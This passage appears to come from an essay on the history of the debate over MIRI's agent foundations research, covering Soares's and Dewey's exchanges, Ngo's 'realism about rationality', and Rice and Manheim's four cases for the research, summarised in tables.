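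The lack of supporters is weaker evidence than the lack of applications, for a reason Dewey himself gave. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. Experts can overlook good work by people who write in an unfamiliar style and publish outside the usual places.

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it had little new to offer AI researchers. It combined ideas they already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching a tree of actions. He pointed to Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful theory.

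Soares also corrected Dewey's picture of the danger. He worried about design choices that look small early on but make the system extremely hard to align later. He didn't think that the code for an advanced AI had to be free of bugs, or proven safe, to be worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working. It was also likely to make the system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it.

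His example was the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length. Programs that run past the end are still a major source of security holes. This shows that a small early decision can cause serious problems decades later, but not that a missing theory causes such decisions, because the designers of C understood what a piece of text was.

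With this reply, Soares gave up anything like a strict condition for deployment. He kept only the forecast that developers who lack the theory will get stuck or have to rely on guesswork in important decisions.

### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed that the two sides disagreed about what kind of thing intelligence is. He introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for one view. As quoted in *Something like realism about rationality*, this view holds that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity for any object, but an animal's fitness depends on where it lives. Thick fur helps in the Arctic and is a burden in the desert. If intelligence is like fitness, nobody should expect a short, exact theory of it. Ngo wasn't a realist in this sense but was glad that some people were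 working on safety from that view.

It looked like a crux, but people on MIRI's side didn't think their view depended on it. One of them replied that biologists find fitness worth studying, whether or not it has an exact formula. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, said he didn't believe in "a true rationality out there in the world", and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what people use words like "rationality" to describe.

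The clarity reading doesn't depend on realism. It demands an exact statement of the problem and of one ideal solution, and such a statement can exist even if every good practical solution is untidy. In chess, for example, a description of Shannon's full search fits on a page, while the methods of a strong practical program can be a mess of special cases.

A sceptic in the same debate turned the comparison with biology into a stronger objection. Fitness may be fascinating, the sceptic argued, but someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should give one to an animal and see what happens. Even if the theory exists and is worth having, this is an objection to the selection reading, because it implies that people who want safe AI can learn more by studying the systems they will use.

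### Four cases for the research

Ngo's proposal didn't settle what the argument was about, and even its name became "something like" realism because people disagreed about that too. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, tried to sort it out by collecting the arguments for agent foundations. They found four:

| Case | What has to be true | Main objections |
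|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | the research teaches people something useful for safety | it may speed up AI more than it makes AI safe |
| Deconfusion | people can't align AI while they are so confused about agents, and this research makes them less confused | other research also reduces confusion; a loose theory may say little about real systems |
| Precise specification | an exact theory exists, and people can use it to build an AI they understand | good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory; applying one may cost too much |
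| Prediction | an exact theory can roughly predict how any AI will behave, however people built it | the same, for a more ambitious goal |

Of the last two cases, precise specification concerns some AI systems, while the prediction case concerns every one. A single advanced AI that people had built from the theory and could understand would be enough to establish precise specification. It would not establish the prediction case, which also covers systems that somebody else has trained by methods nobody understands. One AI that the theory couldn't predict would refute the prediction case but would not affect precise specification.

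Rice and Manheim count a theory as precise if people can build at least two further layers of reasoning on it. Physics qualifies because engineers can go from the laws of motion to the forces on a beam and then to the design of a bridge. The safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that MIRI's theories would never be precise enough for this. If he is right, both cases that need an exact theory fail. The deconfusion case survives only if a looser theory can help with real systems, which Shah also doubted.

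Rice and Manheim criticized both sides. Supporters had sometimes used more than one case or left it unclear which they meant. Critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute the prediction case to MIRI, although no MIRI researcher appeared to have made it. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, did endorse it.

None of the four cases exactly matches a reading of the demand for an unbounded solution. Deconfusion is closest to the clarity reading, and the claim that alignment is hopeless without the research resembles the deployment reading. The selection reading has no real counterpart, because it is a method for finding problems and the four cases are reasons to solve them.

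### Who asserted what

In terms of the three readings, the disputes look like this:

| Party | Text | Reading asserted | Reading attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2013 conversation | clarity, and selection for the problem about Löb's theorem | none |
| Karnofsky | 2013 conversation | none | selection, because better tools would come later |
| Steinhardt | 2013 conversation | selection, for a problem he preferred | none, though he mistook a selection claim for a deployment claim |
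| Reviewers | 2016 reviews | none | mainly deployment, with the papers treated as designs |
| Soares | 2016 comments | all three | none |
| Taylor | 2017 account | deployment | none |
| Dewey | 2017 assessment | none, but he accepted the need for an explanation | deployment |
| Ngo | 2018 essay | none | the hope for an exact theory, which none of the readings strictly needs |
| Rice and Manheim | 2022 paper | none | none |

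Supporters did shift between readings. It is consistent to hold all three, as Soares apparently did, but using a modest reading to answer an objection to an ambitious one leaves the objection unanswered. When the adviser said that eventual perfection isn't safety, Soares replied that he was filling gaps in people's understanding. That reply didn't explain how filling those gaps would make a real system safer, which was what the grant-maker wanted to know. Soares did give an explanation in his fundraising post, where he said that most of MIRI's work was meant to put ideas into the field that would lead other researchers toward designs they could align.

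Critics often attacked the most ambitious version. Those who complained about exponential running time misunderstood the paper's purpose. But a funder has good reason to examine the ambitious version, because the modest one is easy to defend and doesn't justify much. If agent foundations is only a reasonable way to find interesting problems, it deserves some money, along with many other projects. It deserves priority only if it is necessary or much more useful than the alternatives. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant, given partly to support a greater variety of approaches, was sensible for a funder that accepted the modest claim and doubted the ambitious one.

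### Two disagreements that remain

Even without the misunderstandings, the two sides disagree about how hard alignment is without a principled understanding of how a system reasons. Soares pictured a vast space of possible smarter-than-human systems, in which the designs people could align are a small target. Christiano, whom Dewey quoted with approval, pictured a large crater with the right behaviour at the centre. In his picture, a system that lands anywhere in the crater will do things like ask its users what they want and avoid deceiving them, which will gradually bring it to the centre.

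Soares thought developers who rely on trial and error would almost certainly miss the target, while Christiano thought they only had to get roughly the right idea of what people want. Neither had a way to measure how large the target is, and the good behavior of today's systems doesn't show how large it would be for much more capable ones.

Supporters and critics also disagree about how easily basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. In 2016, Soares had in mind a shift toward systems whose reasoning people could understand in a principled way, a change as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning.

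The evidence of the ten years since then has supported the advisers' view. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and the advisers thought agent foundations was least likely to help with those. But MIRI had only seven technical researchers and a budget of about $1.75 million in 2016, so its failure to redirect the whole field is weak evidence about what a much larger effort could have done.
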